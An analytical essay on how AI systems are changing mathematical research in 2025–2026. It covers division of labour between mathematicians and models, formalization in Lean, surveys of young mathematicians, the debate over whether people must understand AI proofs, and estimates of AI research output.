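| 1. Consultant | Answers questions about concepts, papers and ideas | Asks, and judges the answers |
| 2. Typist | Writes text or code but doesn't run it | Decides what to write and reviews all of it |
| 3. Collaborator | Carries out a task, runs the code and fixes problems | Reviews each result and sets the next task |
| 4. Research associate | Follows a research plan for hours or days | Writes the plan, steers and audits |

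A single project can involve several levels. At level 4, the researcher supplies a question, the tools and any earlier work. The agent asks about anything unclear, writes a plan for approval and then works alone, keeping a report that the researcher can read at any time. It may pursue a bad idea for too long, and it can't guarantee that its results are new, so the researcher must still check a lot at the end.

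### Dividing a hard problem into parts

*AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail what the mathematicians and the AI each did. The team studied an elastic solid containing a regular grid of tiny pockets of incompressible fluid, a distance ε apart. Tracking every pocket is impractical, so mathematicians look for a uniform material that behaves almost the same way, a method called homogenization. The team wanted to find the equation for this material and prove how fast the error shrinks as ε does.

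The team's system, AIM, has agents that propose and prove lemmas, check the proofs and repair mistakes. It rejects a proof if any of several checkers flags an error, which catches many mistakes but not all. AIM could not solve the problem by itself, so the team divided it into six parts.

| Part | Difficulty, as the team rated it | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding the equations at two scales | Easy | People |
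| Deriving the equation for the uniform material | Medium | People |
| Showing that this equation has exactly one solution | Hard | AIM found the right theorem, and people refined the details |
| Proving ellipticity, a property that keeps the equation well behaved | Medium | AIM, almost completely |
| Bounding the error | Hard | AIM found the approach, and people completed the proof |
| Proving that the solution around a single pocket is smooth enough | Hard | AIM, with hints |

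The final proof fills nearly 17 pages. It shows that the error is at most a constant times the square root of ε, so placing the pockets 100 times closer together cuts the bound tenfold.

AIM did much of the work on the hard parts but kept making mistakes in a long symbolic calculation that the experts found straightforward. It also misread notation until the team put the definitions into every prompt.

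The most important error was in AIM's first proof of the error bound, which looked convincing but relied on an unjustified property of the solution around a pocket. The expert thought the property was probably true and asked AIM to prove it, but AIM failed. The expert then suggested three possible tools, unsure whether any would work, and after several more rounds AIM found a proof using one of them, Schauder theory. According to the paper's summary, the expert provided only definitions, but the prompts printed later also contain lemmas and part of a derivation, so AIM seems to have had more help than that.

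The expert also had to reformulate the problem, because AIM had compared the true solution with an inaccurate approximation. The expert wrote a better approximation, which smooths the correction for the pockets and switches it off near the edge of the material. AIM then produced a more reasonable argument.

### Turning a sketch into a proof

In *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, Kearns and Roth describe a machine learning theory paper they wrote in the summer of 2025 about a network of programs that all learn from the same data, though each sees only some of the variables. They suspected that if a chain of these programs is long enough and covers all the variables, one of them will quickly come close to the best possible prediction. They told the AI system this and the main reason they expected it to be true, and the system wrote out the definitions, the theorem and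 a proof.

The 50-page paper took three weeks, and Kearns and Roth think it would normally have taken months. They already knew roughly how the proofs should go, so the system mostly supplied missing details. It also proved a simple lemma they had not known about, which shortened one of the main arguments. In their more recent papers, AI has contributed some of the key ideas.

They estimate that about three-quarters of the system's proofs are correct. This makes the system very useful to an expert, who can often get it to repair an error, but dangerous for anyone who doesn't check the proofs. If an argument uses ten such proofs and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 6 percent.

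### Checking a paper while writing it

Mitchell Taylor works on partial differential equations, where papers often run to more than 100 pages. Such a paper typically has five or six largely separate parts that must fit together at the end, so a mistake in one part can ruin months of work on the others. Taylor's solution, described in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), is to formalize each part as a checkpoint. Taylor can then take more risks with the later parts, knowing that the earlier ones are correct.

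Taylor took about ten hours of Lean classes in the fall of 2025 and was, by Taylor's own account, probably the worst student. In February 2026, a co-author suggested having language models write the code, and within a month they had formalized two of their joint papers. More than a dozen colleagues have since formalized their own papers the same way.

Autoformalization has also become much easier. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor recall in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that they had to design special workflows in February and March. By November, a basic set of prompts was enough to formalize a paper of up to 150 pages if the paper relied on nothing outside Mathlib. The author still has to confirm that the Lean theorem is the intended one. To practice this check, the group had a model translate a theorem into Lean twice, once with a subtle error, and tried to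 spot the wrong version.

Other tools make the author's role explicit. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents a system that stops whenever a statement has more than one possible reading. The system also proposes repairs to gaps in a paper, but the paper's author makes every decision that could change what it claims.

### What people hand over and what they keep

For *The Social Proof* (2025), a mathematician interviewed 30 others, from PhD students to emeritus professors, and asked whether they had used AI or automated tools in their mathematical work. They mainly delegated chores such as literature searches, typesetting handwritten notes and writing small programs, along with some technical lemmas. The number theorist Samuel Le Fourn described a constant fear of proving something that somebody had proved decades ago. Keyword searches are little help when another field uses different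 names for the same idea.

*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* (2026) similarly reports that the most common use its author heard about was learning techniques from unfamiliar areas. Before AI, Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student, would have had to read a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help.

These reports suggest that mathematicians first give AI tasks whose results they can judge quickly or where a mistake does little harm. They then have it fill in proofs and, since early 2026, formalize whole papers. They mostly still choose the question, decide how to divide it up and judge whether the answer is interesting. Kearns and Roth say that models can't identify what is interesting or useful. But if mathematicians never ask a model to choose the question, their reports can't show how well it would choose.

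Several conclusions from 2025 quickly went out of date:

| Topic | What mathematicians reported in 2025 | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New theorems | AI saves effort on chores, and new theorems are not the near-term story | Models proved many well-known conjectures |
| Formalization | Proof assistants are promising, but mostly for the future | People with little training formalized their own papers |
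| AI-written submissions | They are easy to recognize because they are trivial or wildly speculative | Wrong proofs became hard to tell from correct ones |

Even reports from 2026 can be too pessimistic about AI. In March, *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) said that AI had not yet solved any major open problem that most mathematicians had heard of. Two months later, OpenAI's model disproved the unit-distance conjecture.

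Henry Yuen had a similar experience with a single problem. Players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once, and the problem is to determine how fast their chance of winning all of them falls as the number of copies grows. Yuen proved a weak bound in 2016 and left a stronger one open. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 made little progress on the problem in early July. About a month later, OpenAI published a proof by an internal model. A mathematician's experience with a public model is therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do, let alone future ones.

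### How many mathematicians use AI

The best available counts of AI use come from statements in papers. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) found that the share of new mathematics papers on arXiv acknowledging any use of AI rose from 4 percent in April to 25 percent in August. That month, 6 percent of new papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

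Many authors don't say whether they used it. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, read all 152 papers that appeared in two areas of mathematics during one week in September:

| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI helped with the mathematics | 53 | 35% |
| AI helped only with language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5% |
| No use of AI | 6 | 4% |
| No statement | 85 | 56% |

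The true share of papers that used AI for the mathematics is between 35 and 91 percent, depending on how many of the 85 papers without a statement on AI use did so. De Bie emailed the authors to ask for a statement and had 33 replies by mid-October, in which several authors promised to add one. The range should narrow soon, because the publisher Springer plans to require such statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026.

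Surveys can ask about use directly, but those so far mostly measure how people feel about it. In the fall of 2026, three graduate students at MIT wrote a questionnaire for their own department. It spread to nearly 60 institutions and drew 268 anonymous answers from graduate students and postdocs. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives the main results:

| Question | Negative answers | Positive answers |
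|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | About 70% say it fell | 9% say it rose |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Getting a tenured job | 76% expect it to be harder | 7% expect it to be easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), a Chinese report on the MIT mathematics department survey, says that more than 60 percent of respondents pay for an AI subscription with their own money. About 17 percent spend \$200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT, mostly because they fear falling behind.

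These percentages probably overstate how unhappy young mathematicians are in general. The questionnaire passed from person to person, so its response rate is unknown, and worried people had more reason to answer. Respondents were also asked only whether the probability of "continuing in academic math after your PhD/postdoc" had increased or decreased "over the last couple of months," so the 70 percent would include somebody whose estimate fell from 95 to 90 percent. Still, the answers are so lopsided that selection alone is unlikely to explain them.

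Another questionnaire, *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026), went out in October. Hagen asks mathematicians for public, written answers about AI and their own position in the profession. Hagen says it is not a rigorous survey and is meant to help people work out what they think.

### Time saved and time lost

Most evidence on time savings is as rough as Kearns and Roth's comparison of three weeks with "months". Lean (2026) gives more precise figures for a software project, in which the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify a safety checker for the programming language Move. The work took 27 working days and 39,000 lines of Lean. The estimate without AI was five to six months, so at 21 working days a month, the project went four to five times as fast. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies.

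Both comparisons rely on a guess about how long the project would have taken without AI, which is hard to judge after finishing a proof. People also rarely write essays about projects that went nowhere. Such reports are good evidence of how the work is done and what is possible, but they can't establish the average time saved. To estimate that, researchers could randomly assign similar problems to mathematicians with and without AI, count the failures and include the time spent checking. None of the accounts here included such a comparison.

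The same accounts describe a lot of lost time. Kearns and Roth's system could write complex code very quickly and then get stuck for hours on printing the number of the current step in a loop. It also kept suggesting for days that they return to a finished part of the project, although they had told it not to. In *The Social Proof*, Thomas Leblé complains that every small correction in a chat produces a new text to check from the beginning. Another interviewee, Thomas Bitoun, asked Gemini for a conjecture's source, which even experts had not been able to find. Gemini found it but invented another reference in the same answer.

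A correct proof can also take time to understand. OpenAI's proof of Yuen's conjecture covers the routine set-up at length, but the crucial step appears deep in the paper without comment. Yuen spent about an hour asking ChatGPT why anybody would have tried this approach and still didn't know.

Some of the time AI saves one mathematician is shifted to another, who has to check the output. In the MIT survey, one young mathematician reported that several professors had sent over AI-generated proofs to check. A professor could honestly say such a proof took an afternoon, even if a student then spent a week checking it.

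AI seems to save time most reliably when it points to something specific that an expert can confirm. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. One was in a proof from Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, which the author had long doubted. By contrast, about a quarter of the AI graders' complaints about First Proof's solutions were false alarms. But Castillo-Ramirez's sample is small and informal, and nobody knows how many errors the AI missed.

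### Training students when AI can do the exercises

PhD students have traditionally learned to do research by spending years working through technical arguments. Kearns and Roth worry that students who can get these arguments from AI won't develop the judgment they need to use it well. People need that judgment to notice the quarter of proofs that are wrong. In the homogenization project, someone had to recognize that a convincing proof had a gap.

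Yuen spent a couple of years of graduate school on the problem that OpenAI's model later finished. Yuen learned a lot of mathematics from the struggle and, more importantly, learned that solving hard problems was possible. A student today might get the answer in an afternoon and miss both lessons, but could also use the time saved to work on a harder problem or learn another field. In *Use of AI in mathematical research*, a guide for young mathematicians, Etingof (2026) recommends using AI to learn more mathematics and warns that it can be very productive or very counterproductive.

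Models have been generally useful in research for only about two years, less time than a PhD takes, so it is too early to see what kind of mathematicians these students become. But the MIT survey suggests that some already get less teaching. One PhD student complained that an advisor often answered questions with "just ask the AI".

Kearns and Roth suggest that junior researchers write some papers without AI, even when using AI would be faster, and learn to use it in a separate track. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want graduate programs and hiring committees to rely more on talks, discussions and oral exams, because a paper no longer shows what its author can do.

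Working without AI is a risk for students as long as others use it. One research group that answered the survey shared a problem with a visitor after everyone had agreed to work on it without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed the group's leader a complete AI-generated proof.

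## The dispute over whether people must understand a result

A research group that receives a finished AI proof of its own problem has the theorem, but not the understanding its members expected to gain by working on the problem. Mathematicians disagree about how much such a group has lost, and this disagreement affects what we should count as mathematical output. AI systems produced well over a hundred results in October 2026 alone if a checked theorem is enough, but far fewer if people must also understand a result before it counts.

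### The two main arguments

The best-known case for understanding comes from William Thurston, whose geometric ideas prepared the way for the proof of the Poincaré conjecture. Collas (2026) recounts that Thurston refused to ask how mathematicians prove theorems and asked instead how they advance human understanding of mathematics. In 1994 Thurston wrote that mathematicians were not trying to meet a production quota. The argument goes roughly like this:

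1. Mathematics is valuable because it helps people understand things and think more clearly.
2. A proof helps people in this way only if somebody follows it.
3. So a correct proof that nobody follows adds little.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) supports this view with an example from his own research. He ranks a theorem from an old preprint as his second-best result, although its proof takes only a few pages. The hard part was finding definitions that made the theorem easy to state. He never submitted the preprint to a journal, but other mathematicians adopted the definitions, which ended up in a 700-page book. He made his name with a different paper, which used one of the definitions to prove a well-known conjecture. Bessis thinks the profession rewarded the lesser achievement. But the example also supports the opposing view, because proving the conjecture was good evidence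 that the definition was worth having.

On that other side, András Juhász of the University of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI systems make the discoveries. Juhász wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. A stronger version of the argument leaves understanding out altogether:

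1. Engineers, mathematicians and AI systems use a theorem by relying on what it states.
2. A reliable check is enough reason to rely on it.
3. So a checked theorem is useful whether or not anybody follows its proof.

The two arguments are mostly compatible, because one is about why mathematics is worth doing and the other is about how people use it. The practical disagreement is over how much of a result's benefit comes from the statement and how much from the proof. The claim that a proof helps only those who follow it seems too strong, since just learning that a statement is true can clarify a subject. For example, group theorists rely on the classification of finite simple groups, although very few have read the 15,000-page proof. However, each part of that proof had at least one author who understood it, which may not be true of a proof by an AI system.

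### A refutation that people understood within days

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to determine whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition is met. With *n* variables, there are 2^*n* settings to try. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some positive constant *c*.

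On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-generated algorithms that need 2^(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. For any fixed *c* > 0, this is fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps once *n* is large enough, so the hypothesis is false.

Two days later, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) pointed to simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, who had both prioritized simplicity over the fastest algorithm. It recommended starting with O'Donnell's. Within four weeks, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026) outlined the argument for readers of a general-interest blog. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass then posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained, according to *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026).

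Other researchers began to use the result at the same time, and some of them needed only its statement. Researchers had published hundreds of theorems, if not thousands, showing that some problem is hard if the hypothesis is true. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which the new algorithms don't refute, can support theorems of the same type with weaker bounds. They only had to know that the old hypothesis was false to see that it needed replacing.

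*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) used both the statement and the proof of the refutation. A nondeterministic machine is an imaginary computer that can guess at every step and succeeds if any series of guesses works. An ordinary computer can imitate it by trying all the guesses, which takes exponential time. Strassle proved that less than exponential time is always enough. One version of the theorem follows from the existence of the new 3-SAT algorithms, but Strassle got a stronger version from a more general fact in the proof, which someone who used only the statement would have missed.

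Engineers, however, can't use the new algorithms. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best version tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables or clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that even the best possible tuning of this type of algorithm brings no gain below about 2^6,000 variables. OpenAI's paper doesn't state its threshold, so a person had to read the details to find out that the theorem has no direct practical use.

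### Proofs that people trust but struggle to follow

OpenAI's September result on fluid flow had a different reception. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper was "not written for humans".

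Length is probably part of the reason, since a simple idea is easier to find in a short proof. The results also differed in how much people could learn from the conclusion alone. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shocked computer scientists and removed an assumption behind a large body of work. OpenAI's fluid result covered only the version with an outside force, so mathematicians mainly wanted a method that might carry over to the version without one, and they had to understand the proof to get it.

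The Riemann hypothesis is a mixed case. Pagel writes that Levent Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note and published the Lean code the same day. Mathematicians have long proved theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now drop that condition without reading any of the code. For example, the exact rank of the record elliptic curve now depends on one unproved conjecture instead of two, provided Alpöge's method covers the functions involved.

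But most number theorists already believed the Riemann hypothesis. Many of them hoped that a proof would explain why the primes are spread so evenly, and 17 million lines of code are a poor explanation. A checked but unread proof therefore seems most valuable when its conclusion is surprising or when many other results depend on it. Otherwise, most of the benefit has to come from understanding the proof.

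### Positions in between

Tao treats digestion as a separate stage, and his test for it is whether authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on their result. He would make this a condition of publication, even for results with a formal proof. A strict version of this rule could keep a proof of the Riemann hypothesis out of journals for some time, but number theorists could still rely on the Lean code.

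Tao also gives practical reasons for digestion. Many applications become feasible only after mathematicians have restated a result in its natural generality, found a better proof and connected it to the rest of the theory. AI systems learned from textbooks and papers that people had improved in this way over centuries. This argument describes the past convincingly, but future systems might organize results for each other without any person understanding them. Formal libraries that agents write and reuse would be a step in that direction.

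Etingof and Gerovitch say that mathematics has four functions: discovering fundamental truths, contributing to human culture, providing tools for applications, and developing people's ability to think. A proof that nobody understands can still reveal a truth or provide a tool, but it does little for culture or anybody's thinking. They therefore expect the profession to move away from an "ownership culture", in which careers depend on who proved what first, toward stewardship of a shared body of knowledge. Stewards would interpret AI results, repair the existing literature and pass on what they understand.

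In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) argues that the main question is who decides which mathematics matters. The difficulty of proving a theorem used to be a rough sign of its importance. Now that machines can prove hard theorems on demand, mathematicians have to judge importance openly and revise their judgments as AI improves. Braverman rejects the complaint that this is moving the goalposts. He writes that if somebody invented alchemy, nobody would blame appraisers for lowering the value of gold the same day.

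The comparison with gold works well for prestige but less well for usefulness. Gold would conduct electricity just as well if it were cheap, and a theorem used to show that a bridge design is safe would be just as useful if its proof cost five dollars. Mathematicians' choices about what to admire and teach don't determine what other people will find useful.

In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the number theorist Daniel Litt uses a thought experiment to distinguish proving theorems from understanding mathematics. He imagines a library, written by superintelligent AI systems, that contains every possible proof. Mathematicians who walked in could never prove anything new, but Litt thinks they would be thrilled and start reading at once. He says his job "wouldn't even change at all", because it is to understand things.

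This is persuasive about what mathematicians enjoy, but it doesn't show that anybody else would pay them to read. A real library would also be harder to use than Litt's. He says that in the first round of First Proof, the models solved perhaps eight problems but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Even a library without errors would hold mostly uninteresting theorems, so its readers would depend on somebody's judgment about where to look.

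Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, wants to separate the two goals, with publications serving human understanding and a shared public AI system measuring progress. Runge defines the system's horizon as the set of theorems it can prove within a computing budget *B* with probability at least *p*. A contribution would earn credit for enlarging this set or reducing the computing needed to prove the theorems in it.

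This gives a precise meaning to the claim that a theorem is useful to other provers. It would also reward good definitions, as Bessis would like. If a new definition halved the effort needed to prove 50 known theorems, its author would get credit for all 50 reductions. But somebody would have to choose the test theorems, and trivial contributions would earn credit if many of those theorems were trivial. The system doesn't exist yet, and Runge calls the idea speculative.

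These views give different answers about the same result:

| View | What counts as output | The Riemann proof in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness alone | True, checked statements | A major result |
| Thurston and Bessis | Gains in what people understand | Little so far |
| Tao | Results that people can explain and have absorbed | Incomplete |
| Runge | Gains in what a shared AI system can prove | Unknown until somebody measures them |

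### Whether AI can do the digesting

If AI systems could also simplify, explain and teach proofs, people's lack of understanding might be temporary. But the evidence so far is mostly about AI helping people who already know the subject.

Mazor and Pass write that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the 3-SAT problem and to try out constructions and proofs, but that the main ideas of their simplified proof were their own. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026), which cites their proof, also credits ChatGPT and Claude with help in exploring ideas and improving the text. AI probably made this work faster, though nobody can say by how much without knowing how long it would have taken otherwise. OpenAI is working with three complexity theorists to study its own refutation, including Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis.

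The most ambitious attempt at automatic explanation is OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, a collection of notes on the company's August results. An AI model wrote the notes after reading the finished papers and the chains of thought, which are the long written reasoning of the model that produced the results. The notes describe failed approaches as well as successful ones. In the sphere-packing problem, for example, the original model spent a long time estimating the total size of the negative part of a certain function. This could not work, because the total doesn't show where the negative part lies. The proof succeeded once the model kept track of the location.

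Tao misses this kind of information in AI-written proofs. In a paper by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma often shows where the author had trouble, so readers know to slow down there. Tao calls this natural friction and worries that polished AI prose removes it, leaving a text that is easy to read but hard to learn from. The notes restore some of this friction, and they include a chapter on the quantum games proof whose key step puzzled Henry Yuen.

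Still, the notes are full of formulas that only specialists can follow, and a model that writes up another model's working may make a messy search look neater than it was. A fair test would be to give some specialists a proof with the notes and others the proof alone, then ask each to give a talk on it. Ordinary AI exposition is weaker, as First Proof's October scores showed.

Mathematicians already learn from models. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking them to explain unfamiliar mathematics, among many other tasks, and finds that they are useful but need considerable supervision. Idrissi usually has two or three other models check a promising argument for mistakes before reading it critically. A student who can't yet supervise a model this way may misunderstand the mathematics but feel confident about it.

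Some help may come from software engineering. Letovsky wrote a thesis in the 1980s on how programmers understand code and how a computer might do the same. Since a Lean proof is also a program, Letovsky hopes in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) that some of these ideas will transfer to mathematics. Programmers have long had to maintain code they didn't write, so this seems worth trying, but it is only a suggestion so far.

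Even a perfect explanation takes time to read. If good notes cut the time a specialist needs to absorb a result from ten working days to two, specialists could absorb five times as many results, but they would still fall behind if models produced a hundred times as many. People would then have to choose which results to learn, and Braverman argues that they can't leave this choice to a machine because it depends on what they care about.

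Braverman also argues that society should keep people who understand mathematics because, if machines do most of the thinking, somebody has to be able to question their output. The academic mathematics research community in the United States numbers only about 8,000 people. Supporting a group that small is worthwhile if studying proofs gives people the judgment to oversee AI systems in other areas, which is plausible but hard to demonstrate.

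People also need a motive to do the work. In *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral researcher who has used substantial AI assistance in a few papers, fears that brilliant results will accumulate while fewer people have the motivation, opportunity or ability to understand them. Until recently, a young mathematician studied a difficult proof partly because the next theorem might depend on it. If a model can prove the next theorem anyway, young mathematicians will have to rely more on curiosity for motivation, unless universities start to reward people for understanding what the models have found.

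## Estimating AI output relative to human researchers

Comparing the mathematical output of AI systems and people requires choosing a unit and a stage. The 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October are far fewer than the papers mathematicians publish in a year, but far more than the famous conjectures they settle, so the result depends on the unit. The stage also matters, because a generated manuscript isn't yet a verified result, let alone one that somebody has understood.

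### The human baseline

Human output is usually measured in papers. *An Overview of zbMATH Open Digital Library* (2024) reports that zbMATH Open, a database of mathematical publications, adds around 120,000 records a year. The *Annual Report* of FIZ Karlsruhe, which runs the database, gives a production figure of 133,975 for 2025. *Developing a 21st Century Global Library for Mathematics Research* (2014) lists 92,191 journal articles for 2012 in MathSciNet, a rival database, and growth of about 3 percent a year. At that rate, the MathSciNet count would reach about 135,000 in 2025, close to FIZ Karlsruhe's figure.

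Researchers are harder to count. In *Some Patterns of Research in Mathematics*, Agustín-Aquino (2026) sampled 401 MathSciNet author profiles and estimated that the database has about 521,000 in total, but this includes everyone ever listed, living or dead. About a third of the sampled authors have only one paper, and the median is three.

We can instead estimate the number of active mathematicians from the number of authors per paper. *Bibliometric analysis on mathematics, 3 snapshots* (2021) found that the average paper had 2.10 authors in 2005 and 2.39 in 2015. At 2.39 authors each, 134,000 papers a year have about 320,000 author credits. If an active mathematician co-writes two papers a year, there are about 160,000 active mathematicians, who produce an average of 0.84 papers each per year when papers are divided among co-authors. The estimate rises to 320,000 mathematicians if each co-writes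 one paper a year and falls to 107,000 if each co-writes three.

The cost of a paper depends on how much of a salary counts as research spending. Suppose a mathematician costs \$150,000 a year to employ, including overheads, and spends half of 200 working days on research. These are round numbers for a rich country, and the world average is probably lower.

| Quantity | Rough value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
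| Papers per year | 134,000 | zbMATH Open, 2025 |
| Active mathematicians | 160,000 | Assumes two co-written papers each per year |
| Papers per person per year | 0.84 | Papers divided by people |
| Research time per paper | 120 days | Assumes 100 research days per year |
| Cost per paper | \$90,000 | Assumes \$75,000 per person per year for research |

The last two rows include failed projects, because salaries pay for those too. By this baseline, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts equal about two days of the world's output, or a year's work by 860 mathematicians.

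The baseline also covers much more than the fields where AI has had its best-known successes. Operations research is the most common main field in Agustín-Aquino's sample, followed by statistics. Combinatorics and number theory together account for only 5.5 percent of the authors.

### Published multiples

The largest published estimate concerns research on AI itself rather than mathematics. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) divides the tokens a company can generate in a day by the tokens equivalent to one researcher's working day. OpenAI alone could generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, so OpenAI's computing would be equivalent to about 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes AI systems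 that perform at the level of human experts and cost about as much to run as today's.

By the same conversion, the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took about six billion output tokens, comes to 12,000 researcher-days, or 60 working years. With the full range of uncertainty, it could be anywhere from six to 600 years. The method measures how much work the computers could attempt, not how much of it would succeed. It also treats researcher-days as interchangeable, although 20 million people probably couldn't all contribute usefully to the same theorem.

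*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reports a much smaller figure from OpenAI, which measured 3.1 agent-workdays of running time per human workday in its research organization by mid-August. Because this figure counts running time, an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to it as one that spends eight hours finding a proof. OpenAI also noted that its researchers had more computing power than before and that people still had to steer the agents.

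*Where will all the papers go?* (Craven, 2026) estimates that one person could probably produce two papers a day on minor but useful mathematical problems and read them carefully enough to catch all but subtle errors. Over 200 working days that makes 400 papers, almost 500 times the baseline. This is a guess about what is possible, and nobody has kept up that rate for a year. The same essay describes a mathematician who controls the strategy and every line of the proof, and who finishes in half the usual time with AI's help. Both multiples are plausible, because someone who will accept any problem the model can solve should gain far more than someone who needs the answer to a particular question.

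Other claims can't be turned into a multiple of human output. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls AI systems "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems", which compares ability rather than output. Etingof and Gerovitch write that models can produce a decent result within an hour, but that figure leaves out failed attempts.

The observed increase is far smaller. Nee and colleagues counted 47,127 entries in arXiv's mathematics listing from January to August 2026, 33.5 percent more than a year earlier. To estimate how many there would have been otherwise, they used a weighted average of 18 other arXiv subject listings that had closely tracked mathematics through 2025. This average predicted 42,113 entries, so the actual count was 11.9 percent higher than predicted.

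AI multiplied the number of papers by 1.33 in a year if it caused all of the growth, or by 1.12 if it caused only the excess over other fields. The lower figure probably understates the effect, because physicists and computer scientists also use AI and the comparison removes any boost that all fields share. The higher figure includes growth that would have happened without AI.

Part of this growth came from an increase in the number of active authors. The number of authors with at least five submissions rose by 81.6 percent, while their share of all active authors rose from 2.45 to 3.80 percent. These figures imply that the number of active authors grew by about 17 percent, which accounts for roughly half of the rise in papers.

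### Speeding up part of the work

One reason for the gap between what models can do and what appears on arXiv is that AI speeds up only part of a project. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 60 days' worth of the work 100 times as fast. That part now takes 0.6 days, but the other 40 days remain, so the project takes 40.6 days and goes about 2.5 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share *s* of the work *k* times, then

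overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*]

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the first two rows, a better model makes almost no difference unless it can also take over more of the work. The formula also gives the minimum share of the work that AI must have sped up to produce a given overall speedup. That share is at least half for a mathematician who finishes in half the time, and at least 75 to 80 percent for a project that goes four to five times as fast, like Ilya Sergey's verification of the Move checker.

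Another estimate comes from Tao's three stages of generation, verification and digestion, which used to take roughly equal effort. If AI made generation and verification instant but did not speed up digestion, mathematicians could produce three times as many digested results.

The formula leaves out the new work that AI creates, such as finding the mistakes in its proofs. If this work adds 20 days to the 100-day project, the total with AI rises from 40.6 to 60.6 days and the speed-up falls from 2.5 to 1.65.

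### When results wait for the slowest stage

Amdahl's law fits a mathematician who moves on to the next task as soon as AI finishes the last one. Across the profession, different people often do different stages and can't easily switch. For example, a company's engineers can't referee a paper in algebraic geometry. When people can't switch, long-run output equals the output of the slowest stage, and unprocessed results pile up in front of it.

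Suppose that every month AI systems generate 700 correct results, experts verify 200 and other mathematicians digest 20. After a year, people have digested 240 results. Another 2,160 verified results are waiting for someone to study them, and 6,000 are waiting for verification. Doubling generation would add 8,400 results to those waiting for verification without raising the number digested, whereas doubling the rate of digestion would raise that number to 480.

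A long queue of results still has some value, because people can pick the best 20 instead of taking whatever arrives. But choosing takes time, and a queue too long to search is not much better than a short one.

Kontorovich made a similar comparison in September 2025, and thought that new mathematics was growing exponentially at a faster rate than formal libraries, in which case formalization would never catch up. AI agents have since written several times as much formal code as Mathlib contains, so formal code is probably now growing faster than new mathematics when measured in lines. It is less clear whether the range of topics it covers is also growing faster, because so much of the new code serves a single theorem.

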